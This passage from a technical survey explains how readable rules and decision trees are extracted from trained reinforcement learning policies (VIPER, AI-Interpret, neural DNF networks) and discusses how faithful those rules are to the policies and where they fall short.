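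1. Let the current policy act for a fixed number of runs. In the first round this is the network, and after that it is the latest tree.
2. Record the network's choice of action in every situation visited, and add these pairs to the data from earlier rounds.
3. Draw a training sample from all the data, giving more weight to situations where a mistake would be costly.
4. Train an ordinary decision tree on the sample.

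After the last round, VIPER keeps the tree that did best in validation. For the video game Pong, Bastani and colleagues used 80 rounds of ten games each.

The weight of a situation s in the third step is

$$V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

Here Q(s, a) is the total reward to expect if the network takes action a now and then carries on as usual, and V(s) is the total to expect if it takes the action it would choose itself. The weight is therefore the reward lost by taking the worst possible action instead of the network's choice. Suppose the delivery robot loses 1 point by stopping in an empty corridor and 100 points by driving on towards a person. A situation with a person ahead is then 100 times as likely to enter the sample as one with an empty corridor, and the tree learner will use its questions mainly to get such cases right.

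Bastani and colleagues also prove a bound for a general version of the method. Over T steps, the best copy's expected return falls short of the network's by at most Tε plus a small term, where ε is the average weighted error in training. The proof requires a convex loss function, which decision trees do not have, so the bound does not strictly apply to VIPER.

A small example shows why counting disagreements can mislead. A corridor has a starting cell in the middle and nine more cells on each side. A door in the eighth cell to the left leads to a prize of 30, and the last cell on the right holds a prize of 29.5. The trained policy walks left and goes through the door. A copy that always walks left agrees with the policy in nine of the ten cells it visits, but it misses the door and earns nothing. A copy that always walks right agrees with the policy in only one of the ten cells it visits,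 but it earns 29.5. The copy that walks right is therefore the better controller, even though it is almost entirely wrong as a description of the trained policy.

VIPER's trees performed well in four tasks. Converting a tree directly would give one rule per leaf, and the number of leaves is calculated here from the number of nodes.

| Task | Nodes | Leaves | Tree's score | Network's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
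| Cart-pole (balancing a pole on a cart) | 3 | 2 | 200 | 200 |
| Simplified Pong | 31 | 16 | 250 | 250 |
| Atari Pong | 769 | 385 | 21 | 21 |
| Half-cheetah (a simulated running robot) | 9,757 | 4,879 | 4,014 | 4,189 |

The first three scores are the highest possible. On Atari Pong, DAGGER needed a tree with 7,967 nodes to match the performance of VIPER's 769-node tree. The Pong network used images from the screen, while the trees used a few numbers such as the ball's position and velocity. A copied policy can therefore use more readable inputs than the original if someone supplies them.

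Few people would read 385 rules, and *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees do not achieve the best trade-off between size and performance. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) points out a more basic limit, that the extracted tree will perform badly if trees approximate the original policy badly.

### What Bastani and colleagues proved about the trees

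Bastani and colleagues chose trees mainly because existing tools can verify them. In their simplified Pong, a ball bounces around a box and the player moves a paddle along the bottom. They wanted to prove that the tree never loses, assuming a minimum vertical speed for the ball. They only needed to show that a ball starting in the upper half always returns there within 40 steps, since the same argument then applies again. They wrote the movements of the ball and the paddle as a formula and used the Z3 solver to search for an exception.

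Z3 found that if the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle can move back and forth and miss it. Testing had not revealed this fault, since the tree had scored a perfect 250. Bastani and colleagues repaired it by adding one condition at the top of the tree that selects a safer action in that region. Lengthening the paddle slightly also worked. With either change, Z3 proved in under five seconds that the tree never loses.

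Bastani and colleagues note that the original network did not lose from that position. The copying introduced the fault, and an inspector who assumed that the tree described the network would have blamed the network. The proof for the repaired tree does not apply to the network either, because Bastani and colleagues could not rule out other failures in it.

The other proofs are narrower in scope. For cart-pole, Bastani and colleagues used Z3 to prove that the pole stays up for the first ten steps, under a linear approximation of the physics. They also wanted to prove that the system settles at its target position, but neither the network nor the tree extracted from it had this property, despite perfect scores. They then extracted a new tree from a conventional controller and proved that, with this tree, the system settles if it starts close enough to the target.

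The Atari Pong experiment had no model of the game, so it measured how far a situation can change before the decision tree picks another action. This took under three seconds per situation. For a neural network, a specialised solver took between 12 seconds and 11 minutes to make the same measurement in each of four situations, and it reached a one-hour time limit on the fifth.

### Logical Program Policies

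VIPER learns from a network that can be queried at every step, whereas Silver and colleagues wanted to learn from a handful of recorded games. Their Logical Program Policies, introduced in the first section, use a formula that accepts or rejects each possible click on a grid. Each demonstrated click is a positive example and every other click in the same situation is a negative one, so one click on a 10 × 10 grid gives 1 positive example and 99 negative ones. Some negative labels are wrong, because another click may have been just as good, but Silver and colleagues expect few such errors.

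The method generates its own predicates from a small language. A predicate starts at the clicked cell, or at a cell with a given value, and checks the contents of that cell or of others nearby. A grammar assigns each predicate a probability, which falls as the predicate gets more complicated. Looking two cells away, for example, is a hundred times less probable than looking one cell away. The method adds predicates in order of probability, fits decision trees to the examples as it goes, and turns each tree into a DNF formula h. It scores the formula by

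$$\prod_{\text{literals } f \text{ in } h} p(f) \;\times \prod_{\text{demonstrated } (s,a)} \pi_h(a \mid s)$$

A formula's score is the product of its *prior* and its *likelihood*. The prior favours formulas with few, simple predicates. The likelihood is the probability of the demonstrated actions under the formula's policy. If a formula accepts only the demonstrated click in each of ten situations, its likelihood is 1. If it accepts one extra click each time, its likelihood is (1/2)¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. A formula that rejects a demonstrated click and accepts another one instead has likelihood zero, however well it fits the other demonstrations. The 25 formulas with the highest scores then choose actions by a weighted vote.

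Silver and colleagues' method could win every test case in each of six games after five or fewer demonstrations. To see which parts of the method mattered, they removed them one at a time. When they replaced the prior with one that treated all formulas alike, the success rate fell from 100% to 44% in a chess-like game and to 78% in a game about catching a rabbit, and stayed at 100% in the other four. Each game had only nine test cases, so 44% means four wins. A neural network that used the same predicates won every test case in only one of the six games and won none in two.

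A preference for simple formulas does not guarantee short ones. Silver and colleagues report that some of their policies contained around 250 basic elements of the language.

### AI-Interpret

Skirzyński and colleagues found two obstacles to using Logical Program Policies for readable descriptions. Users cannot limit the length of the formula, and a few odd demonstrations can prevent the method from finding any formula. Their algorithm, AI-Interpret, sets a maximum width for the formula and discards some demonstrations when it cannot find a good enough one.

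AI-Interpret was tested on policies for a planning game. The player chooses one of six three-step routes, and twelve places along the routes hide rewards or losses. The player loses a point for each place revealed. The policy decides which place to reveal next and when to stop looking. In one version the largest amounts are at the ends of the routes, in another they are at the beginning, and in a third the amounts are equally large everywhere. The policies came from dynamic programming, which computes the best possible choices, so these experiments did not involve a neural network. AI-Interpret could be applied to a network's behaviour in the same way.

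The algorithm works as follows:

1. Record 64 runs of the policy for each version of the game. Describe every decision by the truth values of 14,206 predicates, which a grammar generates from 41 basic ones. One of them asks whether the last value revealed was a 48.
2. Group similar decisions into clusters, 18 or 23 of them depending on the version. Ignore any cluster with less than 2.5% of the decisions.
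3. Run Logical Program Policies on the decisions in the remaining clusters, once for each maximum width from 1 to 5. Only actions that the original policy ranks below its best choice count as negative examples.
4. Play 100,000 games with each resulting formula. Among those whose reward is within 2.5 percentage points of the best, choose the one with the fewest predicates.
5. Accept this formula if it earns at least 70% of the original policy's reward, with a tolerance of 2.5 points. Otherwise, remove the cluster with the lowest score and return to the third step.

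If no clusters are left, AI-Interpret reports that it has found no solution. The score of a cluster C in a set of decisions D is

$$P(h_C \mid C) \times \frac{|C|}{|D|}$$

where h_C is the best formula for that cluster alone and P(h_C | C) is its probability given the cluster's decisions. Clusters therefore go early if they are hard to describe or if they are small.

The extracted rules are short. If the largest amounts are at the ends of the routes, the rule is to reveal the ends until a 48 appears and then stop. If the largest amounts are at the beginning, the rule is to reveal all three first steps and then stop. The rule for the third version is more complicated. It starts with the first two steps of the most promising route and moves on to the ends once a 10 appears.

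| Where the largest amounts are | Original policy | Rules | Share of reward kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ends of the routes | 39.97 | 39.17 | 98% |
| Beginning of the routes | 30.14 | 28.47 | 94% |
| Equally large everywhere | 9.33 | 7.03 | 75% |

Skirzyński and colleagues' claim that all three rules perform almost as well as the originals is fair for the first two, but the third loses a quarter of the reward. The researchers also turned the rules into flowcharts for people to follow, and a later section covers the trials of those flowcharts.

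### Does the clustering matter?

Skirzyński and colleagues tested whether the clusters were necessary by comparing their method with two others on twelve problems. Each problem paired one of four versions of the game with 8, 64 or 128 recorded runs, and each method had ten attempts at each problem. Logical Program Policies used the same width limits but did not discard any demonstrations. Binary-Interpret discarded demonstrations at random, half of them at a time.

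| Method | Attempts that gave a formula | Average share of reward |
|---|---|---|
| AI-Interpret | 120 of 120 | 87.3% |
| Binary-Interpret | 40 of 120 | 31.1% |
| Logical Program Policies | 26 of 120 | 19.5% |

The averages on the right count a failed attempt as zero. In their successful attempts, the two competitors kept about 93% and 90% of the reward, so the formulas they found were good. Most of these successes came from the version with the largest amounts at the ends, where AI-Interpret also kept at least 98%. The clustering made it possible to find a formula for the harder versions.

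AI-Interpret returned the same answer every time when given 64 or 128 recorded runs, but with only 8, its answers varied on most versions of the game. The final decision trees had fewer than three nodes on average and never more than eight.

### What the discarded behaviour might contain

All but one of AI-Interpret's descriptions in these tests left out some of the recorded decisions. On average, the final formula was based on 59% of them. The share was 84% for the version with the largest amounts at the ends of the routes and close to half for the other three. These percentages do not measure fidelity, because a formula may fit decisions that the algorithm discarded. It may also accept several actions where the policy chose only one, and then choose among them at random. Skirzyński and colleagues do not report fidelity, which is how often the rules and the original policy choose the same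 action.

The rules were meant to teach people a good way to plan, so if a simple rule keeps most of the reward, it hardly matters that the original policy may do something cleverer in unusual cases. Those differences matter more to an auditor who wants to know what a policy does, because the unusual cases may be the reason for the audit.

Suppose AI-Interpret describes the delivery robot, and 2% of the recorded decisions involve a sensor fault. If these form their own cluster, the algorithm ignores it from the start because it is below the 2.5% limit. The resulting rule set might contain only the rules about people and the dock. If it fitted all the other decisions, it would match at least 98% of the total, but a reader would wrongly conclude that the robot drives on with a broken sensor. It is more dangerous when a reader wrongly concludes that the robot stops. If the robot stopped for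 people except when its battery was nearly empty, the rule set could contain "person ahead AND closer than 2 m" without the exception, and the reader would believe that the robot was safe.

Clusters above the limit can also be removed if they are small. A cluster with 30% of the decisions and a formula of probability 0.1 scores 0.03. A cluster with 3% of the decisions and a formula of probability 0.9 scores 0.027, so the algorithm would remove it first, although it is much easier to describe. The clustering may also miss rare behaviour entirely, because the 64 recorded runs may contain no example of it.

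The reward test in the last step does not protect against these omissions. Reward is averaged over many games, so a rare difference barely changes it, and two policies can earn similar rewards in different ways, as in the corridor example. One could check for omissions directly by running the original policy on new situations and counting how often the rules choose the same action, separately for common and rare kinds of situation. This would add little computation, since AI-Interpret already plays 100,000 games with every candidate formula.

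### Describing people's strategies with Human-Interpret

The reward test fails more visibly when the original policy is poor. *Automatic discovery and description of human planning strategies* (Skirzyński, Jain and Lieder, 2023) applied the same approach to 180 people who had played the planning game. Its method, Human-Interpret, groups the players' clicks into strategies and describes each one with a version of AI-Interpret. If a weak strategy earns 1 point and the best possible policy earns 100, a formula that earns 50 passes a test that requires 70% of the strategy's reward, even though it describes a much better player.

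Human-Interpret therefore limits the *divergence*, which is the difference in reward between the formula and the strategy, divided by the best possible reward. The divergence in this example is 49%, so a strict limit would reject the formula. But the new test still compares only rewards, so the copy that always walks right in the corridor would pass. Its divergence is less than 2% in absolute value, although it agrees with the original in only one cell out of ten.

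The 2023 experiment had a better basis for comparison, the 79 strategies that Jain and several colleagues had identified in a 2022 study by going through the players' clicks by hand. Human-Interpret runs ten times and keeps the strategies that appear in at least seven runs. A typical result contained five strategies, four of which matched strategies from the manual analysis. Those four accounted for 51.3% of the players' clicks and decisions to stop.

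On average, 80% of the strategies Human-Interpret returned were genuine by this standard, and it found 40% of those it could have found. The 40% is out of the ten manually identified strategies that it found at least once in 21 runs, and would be lower if the strategies it never found were included. Its descriptions made the players' choices more than twice as probable as random clicking would, but the manual descriptions fitted the same choices better.

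### Textual explanations and states that no rule covers

More recently, Terra, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) measured fidelity directly in *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy*. Their system answers questions such as "When will you do this action?" with a list of conditions joined by "or", so each answer is a DNF rule set for one action. A language model translates the user's question into a database query but does not write the explanation. When Terra and colleagues had three language models write the explanations, the models left out some of the information and made errors in presenting the rest.

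The system first turns each number in the recorded situations into a level, such as "low" or "high". It then groups the situations by the action the policy took and keeps the most frequent ones in each group. A condition consists of the levels that all the kept situations in a group share. If they all have a low signal and a high tilt but differ in everything else, the condition is "signal low AND tilt high".

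To test an explanation, Terra and colleagues convert it into a policy. Each condition gets a weight, and the policy picks the action whose matching conditions have the largest total weight. The weight that worked best was how often the original policy took the action when the condition held. The weights also settle cases where the same condition appears under two actions, which happened about three times per explanation with two levels. The text can still be confusing, since it gives the same condition as a reason for different actions.

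Some situations match no condition. The policies of Silver and colleagues then act at random, and a warning rule set answers "no". Terra and colleagues choose the condition whose central values are numerically closest to the situation and use its action. This always gives an answer, but situations with similar numbers may require different actions, particularly close to a threshold. The explanation also lists only the conditions, so the reader cannot see how far outside them the test policy applies their actions.

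The system was tested on three standard control problems and on a simulator for tilting mobile-phone antennas. The table shows results averaged over several settings, with each numeric variable divided into two levels.

| Task | Same action as the original policy | Situations that matched no condition |
|---|---|---|
| MountainCar (driving a weak car up a hill) | 75.1% | 1.5% |
| CartPole (balancing a pole) | 73.2% | 1.7% |
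| Antenna tilt | 72.6% | 3.1% |
| LunarLander (landing a spacecraft) | 41.4% | 17.2% |

With five levels and better settings, average fidelity across the four tasks rose to 80.2%. Further adjusting the thresholds produced the best result for MountainCar, 93.7%. Terra and colleagues computed these figures on the same set of about 10,000 recorded steps they had used to write the explanations, so fidelity on new situations could be lower.

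Autonomous Policy Explanation, which Hayes and Shah published in 2017, uses an exact procedure to find a short formula that covers every recorded situation for an action. With only two levels, its predicates were too coarse to separate the policy's choices in CartPole and MountainCar. In both tasks, at least one action was recorded with every possible combination of levels. The only formula that covers them all is "always", so the method produced no usable explanation.

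The experiments also show that rules with higher fidelity can earn less reward. The CartPole rules chose the same action as the network in about 73% of the recorded situations but earned only 17% of the highest score, because a few wrong moves are enough to drop the pole. For the antennas, a rule set with 70.4% fidelity earned 10.88 points, close to the network's 11.08, while another with 80.2% fidelity earned only 10.10. An operator might prefer the less faithful set as a replacement for the network, but the more faithful set is the better choice for understanding it.

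Terra and colleagues also tested how much rare behaviour to leave out, and their results partly support AI-Interpret's approach. Average fidelity was 63.1% when they kept every situation in each group and 67.4% when they kept the most frequent 70%. The system builds each condition from the levels that all the situations in a group share, so a single odd situation can remove a level and make the condition too broad. Leaving out the odd situation keeps the condition precise for the common ones. However, the average gives little weight to rare situations, so fidelity can rise even if the rules get most of the rare ones wrong.

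Terra and colleagues think the omitted situations are mostly outliers, and suggest that future work could use the method in reverse to look for anomalies. An auditor may find these anomalies more useful than the rules. The rules would describe what the policy usually does, and a separate list would contain the recorded decisions that the rules get wrong, starting with those where a mistake would be most serious. VIPER's weights already provide that order for any policy whose network estimates the value of each action.

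## Experiments with networks built to be translated into rules

The methods in the previous section fit rules to the behaviour of a finished policy, so the rules and the policy can differ wherever nobody has compared them. Another approach is to design the network so that people can translate its weights into rules. *From Black Box to Executable Logic* (2026) also distinguishes methods that train the logic from methods that extract it afterwards from a fixed network. The main examples in this section are *neural DNF* networks, which Cingillioglu and Russo introduced in *pix2rule* (2021). These networks have a layer of units that act as ANDs, followed by a layer that act as ORs. *Differentiable Rule Induction with Learned Relational Features* (2022) uses the same arrangement with different formulas for the units.

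### A unit that acts as an AND or an OR

A typical unit in a neural network multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, adds a constant called the bias, and passes the total through a curve. In a neural DNF unit, or *node*, an input of 1 means "true", −1 means "false", and values in between mean something less certain. The curve is the hyperbolic tangent, tanh, which turns any total into a number between −1 and 1. Most networks learn the bias separately, but here a formula computes it from the weights:

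$$y = \tanh\Big(\sum_i w_i x_i + \beta\Big), \qquad \beta = \delta\,\Big(\max_i |w_i| - \sum_i |w_i|\Big)$$

The node acts as an AND when δ = 1 and as an OR when δ = −1. A negative weight stands for a negated predicate, and a weight of zero leaves the predicate out.

For the delivery robot's first rule, an AND node could have weights of 6 on both "person ahead" and "closer than 2 m", which gives a bias of 6 − 12 = −6. If both predicates are true, the total is 12 − 6 = 6. If only one is true, the two inputs cancel and the total is −6. Since tanh(6) is about 0.99999, the output is practically 1 or −1. The OR node that combines the robot's three rules has three weights of 6 and a bias of +12, so its total is −6 if no rule fires and at least 6 otherwise.

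Gradient descent trains the network by repeatedly changing every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. This only works if small changes in the weights affect the output, so the nodes use a smooth curve instead of a strict true or false. Some other networks, including Phua's, build a soft AND by multiplying truth values between 0 and 1. Cingillioglu and Russo avoid products because multiplying many inputs gives too weak a training signal. For example, if 19 of 20 inputs are 0.5, switching the other from 0 to 1 changes the product by only about two millionths.

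The weighted sum has a similar problem early in training. An AND node with 44 inputs and weights of size 1 has a bias of −43, while the weighted sum of random inputs usually stays within about 7 of zero. The output is then almost exactly −1 for nearly every input, and small changes in the weights barely change it. Training therefore starts with a small δ, such as 0.1, which reduces the bias here to −4.3. The nodes gradually become stricter as δ rises to 1.

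Cingillioglu and Russo first tested the two layers on a puzzle with ready-made predicates. The network had to learn which hidden patterns make a graph a positive example. In the hardest version, the rules had about 51 conditions on average. The network learned them in a little over two minutes, and the rules extracted from it were 99% accurate. FastLAS, a program that searches for rules directly, had not finished the medium version after 16 hours.

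### Turning rules into action probabilities

A neural DNF policy has one OR node for each action, so it can give several actions or none, as the first section explained. *Neuro-symbolic Rule Learning in Real-world Classification Tasks* (2023) added a fixed final layer in which a class is true only if no other class is. This works for classification but does not produce probabilities. Neural DNF-MT, the network that Baugh and colleagues designed for policies, instead applies the softmax function to the totals d of the OR nodes:

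$$p_k = \frac{e^{d_k}}{\sum_i e^{d_i}}$$

These probabilities always add up to one, even when no action's formula is true. Suppose the totals for "stop", "slow down" and "drive on" are −1, −3 and −3. All three totals are negative and no formula is true, but the robot still stops with probability 79%. Rules translated from the OR nodes would not specify an action for this situation.

Baugh and colleagues therefore add four losses to the usual training objective, each of which penalizes something that makes translation harder:

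- predicates computed by the network that are far from both 1 and −1
- weights of OR nodes that are far from 0, 6 and −6
- outputs of AND nodes that are far from both 1 and −1
- a mismatch between the probability of an action and the truth value of its OR node

The last of these is

$$-\sum_k \Big[\, p_k \log q_k + (1-p_k)\log(1-q_k) \Big], \qquad q_k = \frac{\tanh(d_k)+1}{2}$$

In the example, "stop" has p = 0.79 but q = 0.12, so the penalty is large. If the best policy is deterministic, one probability approaches 1 and the others approach 0, so this loss pushes exactly one OR node towards "true". This loss seems to matter most in practice, because in the settings listed for the Door Corridor task, the losses for weights and AND outputs are switched off and the loss for predicates has a weight of only 3 × 10⁻¹⁵.

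### From weights to a program

After training, the network goes through four steps:

1. *Pruning* removes every connection that the policy can do without. In deterministic tasks, the test is whether the policy still takes the same path. In the others, no action's probability may change by more than 0.001.
2. *Thresholding* sets weights below a cut-off to 0 and all others to 6 or −6, depending on their sign. A step that outputs exactly 1 or −1 replaces the tanh curve.
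3. A second round of pruning removes connections that have become unnecessary.
4. Each AND node becomes a rule, with a literal for every remaining weight.

For a deterministic policy, thresholding applies to both layers and produces a program in answer set programming, a logic language. For a policy that involves chance, thresholding applies only to the AND nodes and produces a program in a language called ProbLog. This program has a line for each combination of AND outputs that can occur, and each line gives a probability for every action.

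A four-cell corridor shows both kinds of program. The goal is at the right end, but "left" and "right" are swapped in the second cell. If the policy receives its position as input, its program has two rules: go left in the second cell, and go right otherwise. If it receives only whether there is a wall on each side, it cannot distinguish the second cell from the third, which needs the opposite action. A deterministic policy would get stuck, so the best policy involves chance. One extracted program goes right with probability 95.9% if there is a wall on the left, and left with probability 58.1% if there are no walls.

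Baugh and colleagues prove that thresholded nodes and their rules always agree. For an AND node with weights of 6, −6 and 0 and inputs of exactly 1 or −1, let m be the number of conditions in its rule that fail. The node's total is then

$$6\,(1 - 2m)$$

This is 6 if every condition holds and −6 or less otherwise, so the node is true exactly when its rule fires. A similar argument works for OR nodes, and the proof also covers translation from rules into weights. So if the thresholded network makes the decisions, the rules describe the policy exactly, given its predicates. The proof does not cover the network before thresholding, or the part of a network that computes predicates from raw input.

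Pruning can also leave rules that are wrong in situations the agent never encountered. In a longer corridor, the agent starts in cell 7, its goal is cell 3, and the directions are swapped in cells 5 to 8. The extracted program chooses "right" in cells 5, 6 and 7 and "left" everywhere else, which reaches the goal in four moves. It ignores the swap in cell 8 because the agent never goes there. If someone placed the agent in cell 8, it would choose "left" and move to cell 9, then choose "left" again and return to cell 8, repeating this forever. The program doesn't show whether the network would have done the same before pruning.

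### Results in Door Corridor, Blackjack and Taxi

The table compares average returns before and after thresholding with those of a conventional network. In the tasks that involve chance, all three policies sample their actions from their probabilities.

| Task | Conventional network | Neural DNF-MT | After thresholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short corridor, position known | −3.00 | −3.00 | −3.00 |
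| Short corridor, only walls known | −9.34 | −9.34 | −9.61 |
| Door Corridor | −8.00 | −8.00 | −8.00 |
| Blackjack | −0.057 | −0.068 | −0.099 |
| Taxi | 7.55 | 7.42 | 7.60 |

In Door Corridor, the agent must turn right, then open and pass through three doors. It sees a 3 × 3 grid of cells, from which the first part of the network computes 16 predicates. The network learned the task in 26 of 32 runs. In 25 of these, the translated program finished in the minimum of eight moves. In the other successful run, thresholding made two actions true at once. Baugh and colleagues note that the extra losses help with translation but make training less likely to find a good policy.

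One of the programs has only three rules, and Baugh and colleagues give possible definitions for the four predicates in it:

- turn right if a₅ and a₈ (there is no open door here, no closed door one step ahead, and the cell two steps ahead is out of view)
- go forward if a₂ (there is a wall in the top right corner of the view)
- open or close the door if a₃ (there is a closed door one step ahead)

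The second rule treats a wall in the corner as a reason to go forward. This works because the corridor always has the same layout, but a wall in the corner does not in itself mean that the way is clear. A reader can notice this from the program and predict that the policy may fail in a different corridor, which would be much harder to do from the weights.

The blackjack program is much less readable. The extracted rules won 40.8% of games, compared with 42.2% for the network before thresholding. The rules' preferred action differed from a reference policy in Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning in about 28% of states, compared with about 20% for the network. Since the only actions are to take another card or stop, the rules and the network must differ in at least 7% of states and could differ in up to 48%.

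One Blackjack program has 37 rules for the AND nodes and 201 lines of probabilities, most of which depend on whether each of several dozen rules fires. The player faces only about 280 possible decisions (18 hands without a usable ace and 10 with one, against each of ten dealer cards), so a plain table would be only slightly longer than the program and much easier to read. The program also takes about two seconds to play a game, while the network takes less than a thousandth of a second. For this reason, the scores for ProbLog programs come from the thresholded networks, whose probabilities match the programs' to three decimal places.

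In Taxi, the agent has to drive to a passenger, pick them up and take them to a hotel. Baugh and colleagues could not find settings that let neural DNF-MT learn this task directly. Instead, they trained a conventional network and then trained neural DNF-MT to reproduce its action probabilities, so this result depends on imitation, like those in the previous section. After thresholding, the ten resulting networks failed to finish within the 200-step limit from an average of 3.3 of the 300 possible starting states. The average return was slightly higher after thresholding than before, so it does not reveal these failures.

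The Taxi rules are hard to read because the network receives the whole situation as one of 500 state numbers instead of the positions of the taxi and the passenger. Each state number has its own predicate, and some of the extracted rules consist of more than a hundred conditions such as "not state 14" and "not state 21". Exactly one state number is true at any time, so a rule like this applies in every state it does not mention.

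All of these tasks are small. The corridors have at most 11 cells, and the policies have between 4 and 64 AND nodes before pruning. The results therefore show that the method can work, but give little evidence about policies too large to write down as a table.

### Editing a policy through its rules

The translation works in both directions, so people can edit a program and turn it back into a network. Baugh and colleagues tested this with two variants of Door Corridor, one where the agent has to use its door-opening action on the goal from the cell in front of the goal, and one where it has to use the action while standing on the goal.

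For the first variant, they changed the rule for going forward from "a₂" to "a₂ and not a₁", and added a rule to use the door-opening action if a₁ and a₁₂ are true and a₃ is false. An AND node with a weight of 6 for a₂, −6 for a₁ and 0 for everything else encodes the new forward rule in the network. For the second variant, they added a condition to the rule for turning right and wrote another rule for the door-opening action. Both edited networks finished in the minimum number of moves without retraining.

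A conventional network trained on the original task failed both variants. This comparison shows that the rules are convenient to edit, but not that they adapt better, because people edited them using knowledge of the new task that the conventional network never received. The edits also relied on the predicates a₁, a₁₁ and a₁₂, which the original program did not need but which, by luck, helped distinguish the situations near the goal. If the network had computed no predicate that helped distinguish them, no edit to the rules would have been enough.

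### Why thresholding changes decisions

Thresholding treats all the remaining weights as equally important, although the network may rely on their differences. In the failed Door Corridor run, for example, one OR node had weights of 1.29, 0.76 and 4.33 on three AND nodes, whose outputs in one situation were −0.51, 0.92 and −0.78. The OR node's total was about −1.3, so the action was off. Thresholding made all three weights 6 and rounded the AND outputs to −1, 1 and −1. The total became 6, so the action was on at the same time as another action.

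AND nodes have the same problem. Baugh, Perreault and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Neural Disjunctive Normal Form Models*, give an example with the weights

$$(-6,\; -2,\; -2,\; 2,\; -6)$$

for the predicates a₁ to a₅. The largest weight is 6 and the sizes add up to 18, so the bias is 6 − 18 = −12. If all five conditions hold (a₄ true and the others false), the total is 18 − 12 = 6. A condition that fails lowers the total by twice the size of its weight:

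| Conditions that fail | Total | Node |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | true |
| One with weight 2 | 6 − 4 = 2 | true |
| Two with weight 2 | 6 − 8 = −2 | false |
| One with weight 6 | 6 − 12 = −6 | false |

The node is therefore true when a₁ and a₅ are both false and at least two of the three conditions "not a₂", "not a₃" and "a₄" hold. No single rule can express this 2-of-3 condition.

With a cut-off below 2, thresholding gives a rule that requires all five conditions. The node is true in four of the 32 combinations of predicate values, and this rule fires in only one of them. With a cut-off between 2 and 6, the rule becomes "not a₁ and not a₅", which fires in all four of those combinations but also in four others. Three rules describe the node exactly:

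- not a₁, not a₅, not a₂, not a₃
- not a₁, not a₅, not a₂, a₄
- not a₁, not a₅, not a₃, a₄

In the neural DNF-MT paper, Baugh and colleagues discuss a stricter bias for AND nodes, which uses the smallest nonzero weight instead of the largest. In the example, the bias would be 2 − 18 = −16, and the node would be false if any condition failed. However, networks with this bias are harder to train.

### Splitting a node into several rules

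Baugh, Perreault and colleagues instead keep the more flexible bias and split each AND node into as many rules as it needs. When the inputs are exactly 1 or −1, an AND node's total is

$$\max_i |w_i| \;-\; 2 \sum_{i\ \text{fails}} |w_i|$$

The node is therefore true if and only if the weights of the failed conditions add up to less than half the largest weight. The method uses this in three steps:

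1. Keep every condition whose weight is at least half the largest weight, since the node is false whenever one of these fails.
2. Among the other conditions, find every set whose weights add up to less than half the largest weight and that has no room for another condition.
3. For each of these sets, write a rule with all the node's conditions except those in the set.

In the example, half the largest weight is 3. A single weight of 2 is below this limit, but two together add up to 4, which is above it. There are therefore three sets of one condition each, which give the three rules above.

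The new rules agree with the node in every case. If the node is true, its failed conditions all belong to one of the sets, and the rule that leaves out that set fires. If a rule fires, only conditions in the set it leaves out can have failed, and their weights are too small to make the node false. For an AND node that feeds into an OR node through a negative weight, a similar method produces rules for when the AND node is false.

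Baugh, Perreault and colleagues compared splitting with thresholding on ten classification datasets. For seven of them, the table shows how much the F1 score fell when they translated the network into rules. A perfect classifier has an F1 score of 1, and both false alarms and missed cases lower it.

| Dataset | Loss with thresholding | Loss with splitting |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom (edible or poisonous) | 0.316 | 0.029 |
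| Budding yeast genes | 0.159 | 0.007 |
| Fission yeast genes | 0.141 | 0.013 |
| Car (ratings of cars) | 0.122 | 0.027 |
| Monk (an artificial puzzle) | 0.076 | 0.008 |
| Diabetes survey | 0.031 | 0.021 |
| Covertype (types of forest) | 0.036 | 0.043 |

Splitting also reduced the loss on the other three datasets. It was slightly worse only on Covertype, where another network had to compute the predicates from numerical data. The gene datasets come from models with known rules, and the networks learned threshold conditions from them. In the program for budding yeast, for example, one gene switches on if at least two of "a₁", "a₃" and "not a₈" are true, which takes three rules to express.

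The programs were much shorter than decision trees trained on the same data. On the diabetes survey, a program had about 28 rules on average, while a tree had 31,394 branches and a slightly higher F1 score. This comparison exaggerates the difference because the branches cover both "yes" and "no" answers, whereas the rules cover only "yes". The trees were also up to 40 questions deep, so they had probably grown without a strict limit. On the mushroom data, a method that searches for small trees produced trees with only three or four branches, about as many as the program had rules, but its F1 score was lower.

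Splitting does not remove all the errors, because it needs inputs of exactly 1 or −1, and the OR nodes receive the outputs of AND nodes, which can lie between those values. In one example, an OR node was true when its inputs were −0.52 and 0.54 but false when they were rounded to −1 and 1. Splitting the OR layer gave worse results, so Baugh, Perreault and colleagues still threshold it.

Splitting time also grows exponentially with the number of inputs to a node, and the number of rules can grow quickly too. For example, an AND node might have one weight of 6 and eleven weights of 0.55. Five of the conditions with small weights may fail, because their weights add up to 2.75, but six may not. The node therefore requires at least 6 of these 11 conditions, like the committee vote from an earlier section, and splitting it gives 462 rules.

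### Predicates that the network invents

If the input is an image or a list of measurements, the network also has to learn the predicates, a task called *predicate invention*. Cingillioglu and Russo tried this with images of coloured shapes. Their network had to find the shapes, learn relations between them and combine the relations into rules. With 1,000 training images, it was 98% accurate on a task with four shapes, but thresholding reduced its accuracy to 51%, no better than guessing. Thresholding worked better on some of the easier tasks, but the rules reliably did better than chance only when the network was at least 99% accurate before thresholding.

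Rules that survived thresholding were still hard to understand. In a task called "between", one extracted rule had eight conditions and was 97% accurate on shapes that were not in the training data. To find out which condition mattered most, Cingillioglu and Russo removed them one at a time. Removing a relation between two objects, identified only by the number 6, reduced accuracy by 18%. They then compared pairs of objects for which the relation was true with pairs for which it was false, but found no connection with shape, colour or position.

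For Door Corridor, Baugh and colleagues used a solver to search for the smallest set of facts about the grid that defines each predicate. The search can find a readable definition, such as "closed door one step ahead", but does not always do so. A successful run involves only eight decisions, so quite different definitions can fit the situations the agent meets but give different results in a new corridor.

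Numerical data allows a simpler approach, in which the network learns the thresholds. For a measurement x, Baugh, Perreault and colleagues use predicates of the form

$$p = \tanh\!\left(\frac{x - t}{T}\right)$$

The network learns the threshold t by gradient descent, like any other weight. During training, T falls from a starting value of up to 1 to as little as 0.1, which makes the change from "false" to "true" more abrupt. After training, the predicate means "x is greater than t", so it needs no separate search for a definition.

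Readable rules can contain thresholds that make little sense. One rule for predicting breast cancer requires that feature 0 is above −269.8 and not above 186.8, and that feature 1 is not above 58.7. If the features are in the same order and units as in the published dataset, feature 0 is age and feature 1 is body mass index. Nearly every patient would then satisfy the rule, and the program would predict cancer for them.

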